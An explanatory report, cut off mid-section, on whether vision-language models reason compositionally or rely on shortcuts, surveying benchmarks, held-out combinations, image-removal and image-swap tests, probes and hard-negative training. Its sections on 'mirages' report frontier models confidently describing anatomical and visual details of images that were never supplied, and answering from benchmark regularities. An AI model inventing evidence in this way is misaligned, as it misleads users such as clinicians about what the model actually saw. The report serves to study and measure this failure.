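# Do Multimodal Transformers Reason Hierarchically or Rely on Superficial Correlations?

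## What would count as hierarchical compositional reasoning, and what as a shortcut?

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that processes more than one kind of input, here images and text, using the same architecture as today's chatbots. Researchers call such a network a vision-language model (VLM). VLMs caption photographs, find the picture that fits a description, and answer questions such as "what colour is the object left of the red square?"

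That question seems to need several steps: find the red square, look to its left, and read off a colour. A right answer does not show that the model took these steps, because a simpler regularity in the pictures may lead to the same answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify a scan's hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. It had learned very little about pneumonia, and its score on scans from the original hospitals did not reveal this.

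### From pixels to an answer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text a token is a word or part of a word, and the model begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each position in the sequence as carrying a running state, the residual stream. Every component of a layer takes this state as its input and adds its own output to it. Some components are attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The others are feed-forward blocks, which work on a single position at a time. A head computes a weight a_ij for how much position i should take from position j, and the attention step of a layer amounts to

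new x_i = x_i + Σ (over heads) Σ (over j) a_ij · x_j · W

where x_i is the state at position i and W is a matrix that the head acquired in training. The feed-forward block then adds its output to the result.

Because outputs accumulate in the running state, a later layer can use what an earlier one computed. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the basic case, in which a head in the first layer adds a result to the state and a head in the second layer takes that result as input. The architecture therefore allows several steps in a row, but a trained model may not use them for the red square.

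An image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector. The transformer then processes these vectors as it does the words in a sentence. An object can cover several patches, as in the experiments in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025). When it does, the model has to combine the features of those patches before it has an internal representation of the object.

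The next step depends on the kind of VLM. Image-text matching models, of which CLIP is the best known, use separate encoders to turn the image and the caption into one vector each, then score the match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a caption such as "a photo of a cat" therefore acts as a linear classifier on the image vector. CLIP generates no text, and it combines image and caption only in that final comparison. The most common design for generative VLMs connects an image encoder (often CLIP's own) to a large language model through a small bridge module, according to Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. The language model then processes the image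 tokens and the question together through all its layers and writes the answer token by token.

This report often refers to three tools for looking inside these models. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the presence of something red, from a model's internal activations. Ablation means switching off a component, such as by setting its output to zero or to an average, and checking how the answer changes. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another to test their effect. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ablation and patching also support conclusions only under certain conditions.

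### Two scenes with the same features

Take one image of a red square and a blue circle, and another of a blue square and a red circle. Both contain red, blue, a square and a circle. A model that keeps only this set of features cannot tell the images apart, whatever it does afterwards. The arithmetic is short. Suppose the model represents an object by adding a vector for its colour to a vector for its shape, and a scene by adding up its objects:

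- red square, blue circle: (red + square) + (blue + circle)
- blue square, red circle: (blue + square) + (red + circle)

The order of addition makes no difference, so the two sums are the same vector. That vector lacks binding, the record of which feature belongs to which object.

Given a red cube and a blue cylinder, CLIP is likely to choose a wrong label such as "red cylinder" or "blue cube", as Pearson, Wray and colleagues report in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025). People who must judge a display quickly also sometimes attach the colour of one object to the shape of another. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests a common cause: VLMs process all patches in parallel and have no explicit step that selects one location at a time.

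A model could avoid the confusion by keeping a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, one for "red square" and another for "blue square". Cognitive scientists call this a conjunctive code, and call the shared-feature alternative a compositional code. With a conjunctive code, nothing the model learns about red squares carries over to red circles. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) concludes that binding errors are evidence for shared features, because a purely conjunctive model would have no overlap between objects from which such errors could arise. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They showed the generative model Qwen2.5-VL-7B images of single coloured shapes and compared its internal vectors for every pair. Objects that shared one feature had moderately similar vectors, and the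 whole pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the one a compositional code would give, against 0.63 for a conjunctive code. Since each image held only one object, the result shows how the model stores features but not how well it binds them. Still, it means that a model which mixes up the two scenes has not necessarily memorised anything, since it may represent the features without reliably recording which ones belong together.

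### The steps in one question

The question about the red square has a structure that one can draw, to be worked through from the bottom up:

```
read the colour of
└── the object to the left of
    └── the object that belongs to both groups
        ├── red things
        └── squares
```

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) presents a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions that a program generates from a small set of functions. These functions perform steps such as filtering objects by an attribute, finding those in some spatial relation to a given object, counting them, or querying a property. Running a question's functions on a description of the scene gives the correct answer, so the researchers know exactly which steps the question contains.

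A computation is compositional if it derives the answer for the whole from the parts and the way they combine. Replacing "red" with "green" changes only one node of the tree, so the same computation handles new combinations of familiar parts. A computation is hierarchical if its steps also nest, with the result of one serving as input to the next. The "left of" step, for example, cannot run until the steps below it have picked out an object.

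Now suppose the picture shows a blue circle on the left and a red square on the right. The tree gives "blue", but so does the much simpler rule of naming the colour in the picture that the question does not mention. This rule always works on pictures of two differently coloured objects with the red square on the right. If we add a green triangle to the right of the square, the rule no longer gives a unique answer, while the tree still gives "blue". Another shortcut is to name the colour of whatever is in the left half of the frame, which fails when all the objects are in the right half. A third is to ignore the picture and give the most frequent answer to questions of this type, a behaviour researchers found early on in visual question answering.

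Johnson and colleagues devised a way to measure how often such shortcuts exist. For each question and scene, they looked for the shortest pruned version of the question's program that still returned the right answer, and called it the effective question. If a scene contains two cubes, both brown, then "what colour is the cube behind the cylinder?" shrinks to "what colour is the cube?" The systems they tested made steadily more errors as the effective question got longer, even though they did no worse on long questions than on short ones overall. Those systems predate transformers, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The distinction between actual and effective length still matters, because a question that seems to require five steps may need only two in a given scene.

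All these rules fit Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard test data but fails under more demanding conditions. They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network could therefore classify the images perfectly by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. It used position, and fell to random guessing when the objects moved. All three rules work equally well on test images from the same source as the training images, known as in-distribution data. Telling the rules apart requires out-of-distribution images, which differ from the training set in a way that the tester controls. The definition also depends on what the people who set the task intended, which was for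 the network to use shape, since nothing in the training images marks that as the right rule.

### Sixteen pairs, four withheld

The standard way to control the difference is to withhold combinations. Take four colours and four shapes, which make 16 pairs, and train a model to name the colour and shape of single objects using only 12 of them:

| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
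| red | trained | withheld | trained | trained |
| blue | withheld | trained | trained | trained |
| green | trained | trained | withheld | trained |
| yellow | trained | trained | trained | withheld |

Every colour and every shape occurs in three training pairs, so none is new at test time. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe the general scheme, in which n values per feature and k partners for each value give n × k training pairs and n × (n − k) test pairs. Here n is 4 and k is 3.

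A model could in effect memorise a table with 12 entries, one per trained pair. The table may still work when a trained pair appears at a new size, in a new position or under new lighting, but it has no entry for a withheld pair such as a blue square. If the model falls back on the most similar entry, it will answer "red square" or perhaps "blue circle". Half of that answer is right, but the model can never give the correct full name, so it scores 0 out of 4 on the withheld pairs. A model with a compositional rule identifies the colour with one procedure and the shape with another, and scores 4 out of 4.

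Both models give the same answer to every image of the 12 trained pairs, so accuracy on those pairs cannot distinguish them. A larger or harder-looking test set does not help if it contains only those pairs. In total, 16⁴ = 65,536 different rules are perfect on the 12 pairs, because a rule could assign any of 16 names to each of the four withheld pairs, and only one of these rules is right on all four.

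A general rule could handle an unseen pair, such as a blue square, if the model's vectors are sums of a colour part and a shape part. The vector for blue square then equals the vector for blue triangle plus the one for red square minus the one for red triangle, and training covered all three. Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove that if the vectors are exactly additive and the colour and shape parts are sufficiently independent of each other, seeing each colour with two shapes and each shape with two colours is enough to get every remaining pair right.

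Passing this test does not show that a model can tell the two scenes apart. A model that keeps only a set of features will name a lone blue square correctly, because there is no second object to confuse it with. The comparison below uses the scenes "red triangle, blue star" and "blue triangle, red star", whose color-shape pairs all occur in training.

| What the model has | 12 trained pairs | 4 withheld pairs | Two scenes with colours swapped |
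|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table of pairs | all right | all wrong | distinguishes them |
| Set of features | all right | all right | confuses them |
| Features with binding | all right | all right | distinguishes them |

The held-out test and the two-scene test catch different failures, so neither can replace the other. The literature is not always careful about this distinction. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of combinatorial generalisation, and counts new feature combinations on a fixed arrangement of objects as only one type.

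In tests of this kind, the performance gap between seen and unseen pairs can be very large. In 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues, networks trained on three values per feature, each paired with two values of the other feature, reached nearly 100% accuracy on seen pairs. On unseen pairs, their accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by around 78%. Most were convolutional networks, an older design, but a transformer did not generalise better. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), a robot controller based on a VLM was trained to pick up each object from three of five regions of a table. Its success rate fell from 44% on those pairings to 0% when the same objects lay in the other two regions.

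Uselis and colleagues also gave their networks up to four times as many training images and found that accuracy on unseen pairs stayed 60 to 80% lower. In that experiment, each value had only one partner. If every red thing was a square and every square was red, for example, a network could not learn from the data which feature the word "red" referred to, so more images of the same kind could not help. More partners per value did help, and this is probably the sounder lesson to take from the study.

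### Three claims that need separate evidence

Saying that a model "reasons hierarchically" can mean that its features run from simple to abstract, with edges and colours in early layers and whole objects in later ones. It can also mean that the model combines parts by a general rule, or that it chains such steps, using the result of each in the next until it reaches an answer. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

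Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that recognise cows by the grass around them. Such a network could well build up from edges to textures to "meadow" and still be using a shortcut. Naming a blue square withheld from training requires combining colour and shape, but it doesn't require chaining steps, because reading the colour does not depend on reading the shape. A model can also chain steps without a general rule. It might use a memorised entry to locate the red square, then pass the position to a later layer that reads the neighbour's colour. This is a real two-step computation, but its first step, at the bottom of the tree, would fail if the question mentioned a blue square.

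Each of these calls for different evidence. Probes at successive layers give evidence about ordering, and withheld pairs give evidence about combination. To test chaining, a researcher could change the intermediate result inside the model from the red square to "the green square" and see whether the final answer changes to the green square's neighbour. Confusing these kinds of evidence leads to wrong conclusions, as 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues illustrate. In networks trained on between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, probes could read the features with 100% accuracy, but the networks themselves got only 60 to 80% on unseen combinations. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on every combination, including those withheld from the networks. The information was therefore available, but the networks' way of using it did not extend to the new cases.

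A model can also reason compositionally in some cases and use shortcuts in others. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues set a strict standard: a model generalises compositionally only if it gets every combination right after training on any permitted subset, and gives the same probabilities whichever subset that was. They regard the last condition as an idealisation, and found only partial structure of the required kind in CLIP and similar models. One should expect partial success, and an average score describes it badly. Suppose a model applies the general rule to a fraction p of the withheld cases and is right with probability g on the rest. Its accuracy is then p + (1 − p)g. A score of 80% fits a model that uses the rule on 80% of cases and always fails otherwise, or one that uses it on 60% and is right half the time on the remainder. The score also doesn't show which cases the model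 solved with the rule.

Results broken down by concept are more informative. Johnson and colleagues trained systems on scenes where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then tested them with the colours swapped. The best system's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders dropped from 85% to 51%, but its accuracy on the material of the same objects dropped only from 90% to 81%. Pearson and colleagues found that CLIP was similarly uneven after further training on simple rendered shapes. It named single objects correctly 96% of the time for trained colour-shape pairs and 91% for withheld ones. The 91% somewhat overstates how well it generalised, because CLIP had already scored 87% on the withheld pairs before this training, and its original web-scale data may well have included them. On spatial relations, all the models in the study struggled when the options included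 captions with left and right exchanged. The researchers found that CLIP's vectors for "left" and "right" are nearly the same, which may explain its difficulty, since even a rule that handles colour and shape well would have little information for telling "left of" from "right of".

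## How much can models answer without the image?

The simplest test for a shortcut in a vision-language model is to remove the image and ask the same question. If the answer is still right, the model did not need the image, because the wording, the answer options or something in its training data was enough. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) cites studies from 2017 and 2018 that found that early visual question answering models relied on such clues. Benchmark makers have since tried to screen out questions that models can answer this way. MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 academic questions with images, revises an older benchmark by removing the questions text-only models could solve. Recent models still answer nearly half of its questions correctly without the images.

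### Scores with the images removed

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5-Pro and Gemini 3-Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The benchmarks were MMMU-Pro, two on video (Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three on medicine and biology: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions). The runs without images used the same prompts, which still referred to an image and didn't mention that it was missing.

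The researchers define a model's mirage score as its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. GPT-5.1, for example, got 76% of MMMU-Pro right with images and 48% without, which gives a score of about 63%. The models averaged 70–80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. The score is somewhat misleading because it does not correct for lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions all have yes-or-no answers, so a model that got 75% right with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 67%, even if the questions contained no clues.

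A model can score above chance even on questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 175 such questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five options. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, accuracy without images fell to 20%, so GPT-5 had probably been using associations between certain questions and sets of options. GPT-4o scored only 3% without images, mainly because it refused to answer. A low score on this test can therefore result from caution, and is little evidence of how a model uses an image when it has one.

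Asadi and colleagues sent 200 questions about non-existent images to several models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and two Claude models. On average, over 60% of the responses were mirages, in which the model described visual details without expressing doubt. When the researchers added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer. A visually detailed explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used an image.

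ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The questions must therefore contain patterns that predict the answers, but the result does not show that the frontier models used those patterns. As far as anyone knows, they had not been trained this way, and they scored lower.

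Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of leaving out the image. In "mirage mode" they gave GPT-5.1 the question without mentioning the missing image, while in "guess mode" they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23, higher in guess mode for five, and tied for two. Benchmark makers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by asking a model to guess, so they will miss some. The researchers suggest that the model has two ways of operating and exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark only in mirage mode. They did not examine the model's internals, and they call their account of the mechanism inferential. The extra instruction may instead have simply made the model more hesitant.

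### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for filtering existing benchmarks. They run every candidate model without images, delete each question that at least one model got right, and compare the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The table gives accuracy in percent. The column without images is calculated from their counts of correct answers.

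| Benchmark | Model | No images | Images, all questions | Images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
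| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

The paper states that for every model-benchmark pair, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. These counts do not quite match that claim, since images raised Gemini-3-Pro's score by 37 points from a base of 32 on MicroVQA, and by 40 points from a base of 38 on MedXpertQA-MM. The claim and the counts may come from different runs.

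The changes in ranking are also small. After cleaning, Gemini-3-Pro stays first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swap places on two. The models that swap are then only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, which could easily be chance. The more informative change is that GPT-5.1 loses the eight-point lead it had over Gemini-2.5-Pro on the full MMMU-Pro.

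B-Clean also deletes many questions whose text gives no clue to the answer. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark with no flawed questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) checked this with five other models on ten sets of questions. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from pure guessing. It flagged only 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which are hard to guess.

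Every model answered every remaining question wrongly without the image, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero in the last column of the table. On MMMU-Pro, the three models scored 67–73%. Some of that may be luck, because the models' answers vary from run to run, but most of it must come from the images. On MicroVQA, the same models scored about what random choice among five options would give, so B-Clean gives no evidence that they use the images there.

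### Why training may tolerate a model that ignores the image

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation for mirages that starts from the training objective. VLMs learn to give high probability to the correct answer A, given a question Q and an image V. The training loss is the average of −log p(A | Q, V). The lowest value it can reach is the conditional entropy H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both question and image are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. The difference between the two is

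I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

They define the image's benefit as this quantity, the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once we know the question. If it is small, a model that ignores the image can come close to the minimum loss. For example, if the answer to a type of yes-or-no question is "yes" 99% of the time and the image always settles it, ignoring the image raises the minimum loss by only 0.08 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

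The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that training puts little pressure on such a model to change. A model that uses the image still has a lower loss as long as the benefit of doing so is above zero. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that optimisation favours relying on text because the language model has had so much training before it receives images, but the theorem does not establish this. The benefit also varies greatly between kinds of data, so a model could learn to use images for some questions and not others.

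Ahmed and colleagues measured how much images improved the accuracy of five models in each of ten domains. The gain ranged from 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. On DocVQA the models averaged 12% without images and 89% with them. The gain was similar for questions about text in photographs, but only three points on MicroVQA. As the researchers point out, these gains are not estimates of I(A; V | Q). An image that raises the probability of the right answer from 60% to 99% is informative but does not change accuracy, because the model would have chosen that answer anyway. The gain also depends on the model and the prompt. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, images added between 17 and 40 points on MedXpertQA-MM. Those models had room for extended reasoning, whereas Ahmed and colleagues cut most answers off at 128 tokens.

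A second part of their argument seems more important for interpreting mirages. Ordinary training data always pair a question with the right image, so the loss never depends on what a model does when the image is blank, missing or wrong. Even a model that uses images perfectly could therefore learn to answer as though an image were there when it isn't. An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports this. Further training on correctly paired images and questions raised its accuracy from 49% to 56%, but also raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45% to 96%. When the researchers added blank and wrong images to the training with instructions to decline, the mirage rate fell to 6%, but the model now also declined 22% of questions with valid images. A model's mirage rate can evidently change independently of its use of real images.

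### A question the model could have guessed

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a much stronger conclusion from the work of Asadi and colleagues. He argues that "something is deeply wrong" when a model can rank at the top of an X-ray benchmark without seeing any X-rays. He also argues that many jobs that need visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques, and that a humanoid robot without such understanding is just a demo.

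The benchmark is indeed flawed, but the model that topped it was a text-only model that the researchers had trained for the purpose, so we can learn little from its success about how VLMs work. The high scores of VLMs without images do not support Marcus's conclusion either. A question that a model can answer without the image is a poor test of vision, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that models never use images.

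Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions of the form "does this X-ray show fluid around the lungs?", and the right answer is "yes" for 80 of them. One model, Always-yes, ignores the X-ray. Another, Image-user, says "yes" when there is no X-ray. When there is one, it bases its answer on the X-ray and is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is fluid. We can also replace each X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer is either the same or the opposite.

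| | Always-yes | Image-user |
|---|---|---|
| Right without X-rays | 80 | 80 |
| Right with X-rays | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers that change after a same-answer swap | 0 | 16 |
| Right answers that change after an opposite-answer swap | 0 | 64 |

(The last two rows assume that Image-user's errors on different X-rays are independent.)

Both models have a mirage score of 100%, and neither does better with the X-rays. Yet when Image-user is given an X-ray, its answer always depends on that X-ray. Swapping the images reveals this dependence, which removing them cannot do. The same-answer swap is needed as a control because a model that changed its answers at random whenever the image changed would also change them after the opposite-answer swap.

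Subtracting a model's accuracy without images from its benchmark score does not split the score into visual and non-visual parts. Asadi and colleagues make this split when they call the accuracy without images the "non-visual component". If images raise a score by 28 points, they changed at least 28% of the answers, but the model may also have used the images for many answers it could have guessed without them.

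### Looking for mirages when the image is present

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a model's internal activations when it was ignoring an image it had been given. They trained probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. A response alone doesn't show whether it rests on the image, so they labelled each response by comparing it with what the model wrote when the image was missing. If the answer was the same and the wording similar, they labelled the response with the image mirage-like. If the model had said it could not answer without the image, they labelled the response with the image non-mirage-like. They set the remaining cases aside.

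To stop the probes from simply recognising the topic, the researchers also had another model reword each question four times, then looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. On such pairs from VQA-RAD, linear probes on the residual stream were right 72–75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the response was right 59–62% of the time. On MedXpertQA, the probes' advantage for Ovis was much smaller, 68% against 67%. When the researchers trained on all examples instead of matched pairs, the word-based classifier beat these linear probes on every benchmark.

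So the activations contain some information about the label beyond the words. But the label doesn't establish whether the model used the image. In the example above, Image-user answers "yes" without an X-ray and also on the 64 questions where it correctly detects fluid. If the wording is similar, this procedure counts all 64 as mirage-like, although the X-ray determined each answer. The probes detect whether the model's response would stay much the same without the image or turn into a refusal. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD, but this is less impressive than it looks because the label itself comes from comparing those two conditions.

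Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two sources. In "textual bias", the model answers from regularities in the text without using visual representations. In "spurious images", it builds false visual content internally and answers from that. Rewriting the questions could fix textual bias but might leave spurious images untouched. As part of their evidence, they measured how much the question raises the log-probability of the right answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro and +0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The model still produced many mirages on VQA-RAD even though the question text did not help, which is consistent with it relying on spurious images.

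This evidence is indirect, and nobody has observed such an internal picture. One check also went against the idea. If a mixture of two mechanisms made the other benchmarks harder for the probes, training only on questions that seem to need an image should have raised accuracy, but it stayed at about 58%. The researchers present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and say that testing it will require interventions on the activations, such as ablation or patching.

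### Swapping the image

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) carried out the two swaps from the example on real X-rays. They asked 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a finding was present, then replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. The table shows the percentage of each system's correct answers that changed. RAD-DINO, included for comparison, is a classifier that receives only the image.

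| System | Same-answer swap | Opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD-DINO | 17.7 | 59.5 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about equally often whichever X-ray it was given. The other three VLMs clearly used the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. All the systems fell into the same groups on a second collection of X-rays.

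Removing the image is not enough to test whether a model uses it, as the results for Qwen3-VL-32B show. The model kept 64% of its correct answers without the X-ray and changed 48% of its correct answers after the opposite-answer swap. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of its correct answers stayed the same without the X-ray but changed after the swap. For those questions, the removal test alone would have suggested that the model did not use the image.

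The study also shows that scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. A medical language model with no access to images scored 92% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, and answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. Both radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases outscored the AI systems, the reverse of the result on ReXVQA. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

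A model can use the image without relying on the relevant part of it. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, the three image-using VLMs changed only 18–34% of their correct answers. They changed 3–10% when a patch of the same size covered a far corner. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found something similar with everyday photographs. Without images, the open models they tested fell to near chance on three benchmarks, so they passed the removal test. The researchers then used an image editor to replace an object in each photograph, such as a baseball glove, with something unrelated. When asked whether the original object was there, the six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested it.

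### Changing one detail

Altering an image so that the usual answer becomes wrong can show more precisely what a model takes from the image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a third leg to pictures of birds and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other familiar things. Five leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 100% on the original pictures. On the altered ones they averaged 17%, and about 76% of all their answers were the ones common knowledge would suggest.

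These models used the image to decide whether to answer two or four, since the question, "How many legs does this animal have?", did not name the animal. But they seem to have recognised the animal and recalled its usual number of legs instead of counting. Removing the image, or swapping a bird for a dog, would have suggested that the models were using the image properly. Of these tests, only adding an extra leg to the animal can show whether a model is counting or recalling.

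The effect varies with the subject of the image. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 93% on original counting images but 15% on altered ones, and that 85% of its answers to the altered images followed prior expectations. On industrial images, it scored higher on the altered versions (85%) than on the originals (73%).

Lower scores on altered images can be evidence that a model uses the images. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 medical questions so that one of the wrong options became correct. GPT-5's score dropped from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as a sign that it relies on learned pairings between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its original answers and scored at most 17%, because the 83% that had been right were now wrong. At least 35 points of GPT-5's new score must therefore come from answers that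 changed with the image, apart from random variation between runs. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the new images were harder, as the researchers acknowledge.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) used pictures of objects in the wrong colour to track the conflict between the usual colour and the pictured one through a model's layers. The probability of the usual colour rose in the middle and later layers, and the pictured colour became more probable only in the last few. The study attributes errors on such pictures to the visual evidence taking effect so late.

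## Do image-text matching tests show that models understand how a scene is put together?

A tester can also keep the image the same and change the caption. The model gets an image with two captions, one true and one false, and has to pick the true one. Test makers usually create the false caption by replacing a word, so that "brown grass" becomes "blue grass", or by swapping two, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". Swaps are the stricter test of whether a model understands how a scene is put together, because both captions contain the same words. The model can't find the true one just by checking whether the image shows a cat, a door and something open.

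Models like CLIP score each caption by the cosine between the image vector u and the caption vector v:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The caption with the higher score counts as the model's choice. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of brown grass. CLIP scored "brown grass" at 0.236 and "blue grass" at 0.240, so it picked the false caption.

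### Bags of words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 test cases of this kind. CLIP picked the true caption over one with swapped attributes 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did about as well (63%) on swapped relations, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". The researchers slightly exaggerated when they concluded that such models treat a caption as an unordered bag of words. Given a caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP picked the original 46% of the time on one set of photographs and 59% on another, well above the 20% expected by chance.

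Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the models' insensitivity to word order to how they are trained. CLIP learns from batches of N images and their N captions. It computes all N × N cosines, and the loss favors scoring each image's own caption above the other captions, and each caption's own image above the other images. If the rest of the batch shows kitchens and traffic, the words "horse", "grass" and "eating" are enough to find the right photograph. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption with the same words arranged differently, which rarely happens. To check this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval tests, and most models lost little accuracy. Ignoring word order is therefore what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut.

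To add the missing captions, the researchers trained CLIP further on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and included extra captions with parts swapped, known as hard negatives, in each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attributes and 81% on relations.

### A fix that overshot

If every altered caption in training is false, a model can succeed by detecting the alteration. It need not learn which alterations change the meaning. Kamath and colleagues tested this with hard positives, small rewordings that leave a caption true. These are the scores for the brown grass:

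| Caption | CLIP | Trained on hard negatives | Trained on hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass (true) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

The model in the middle column now ranks brown above blue, as it should, but it ranks chestnut last.

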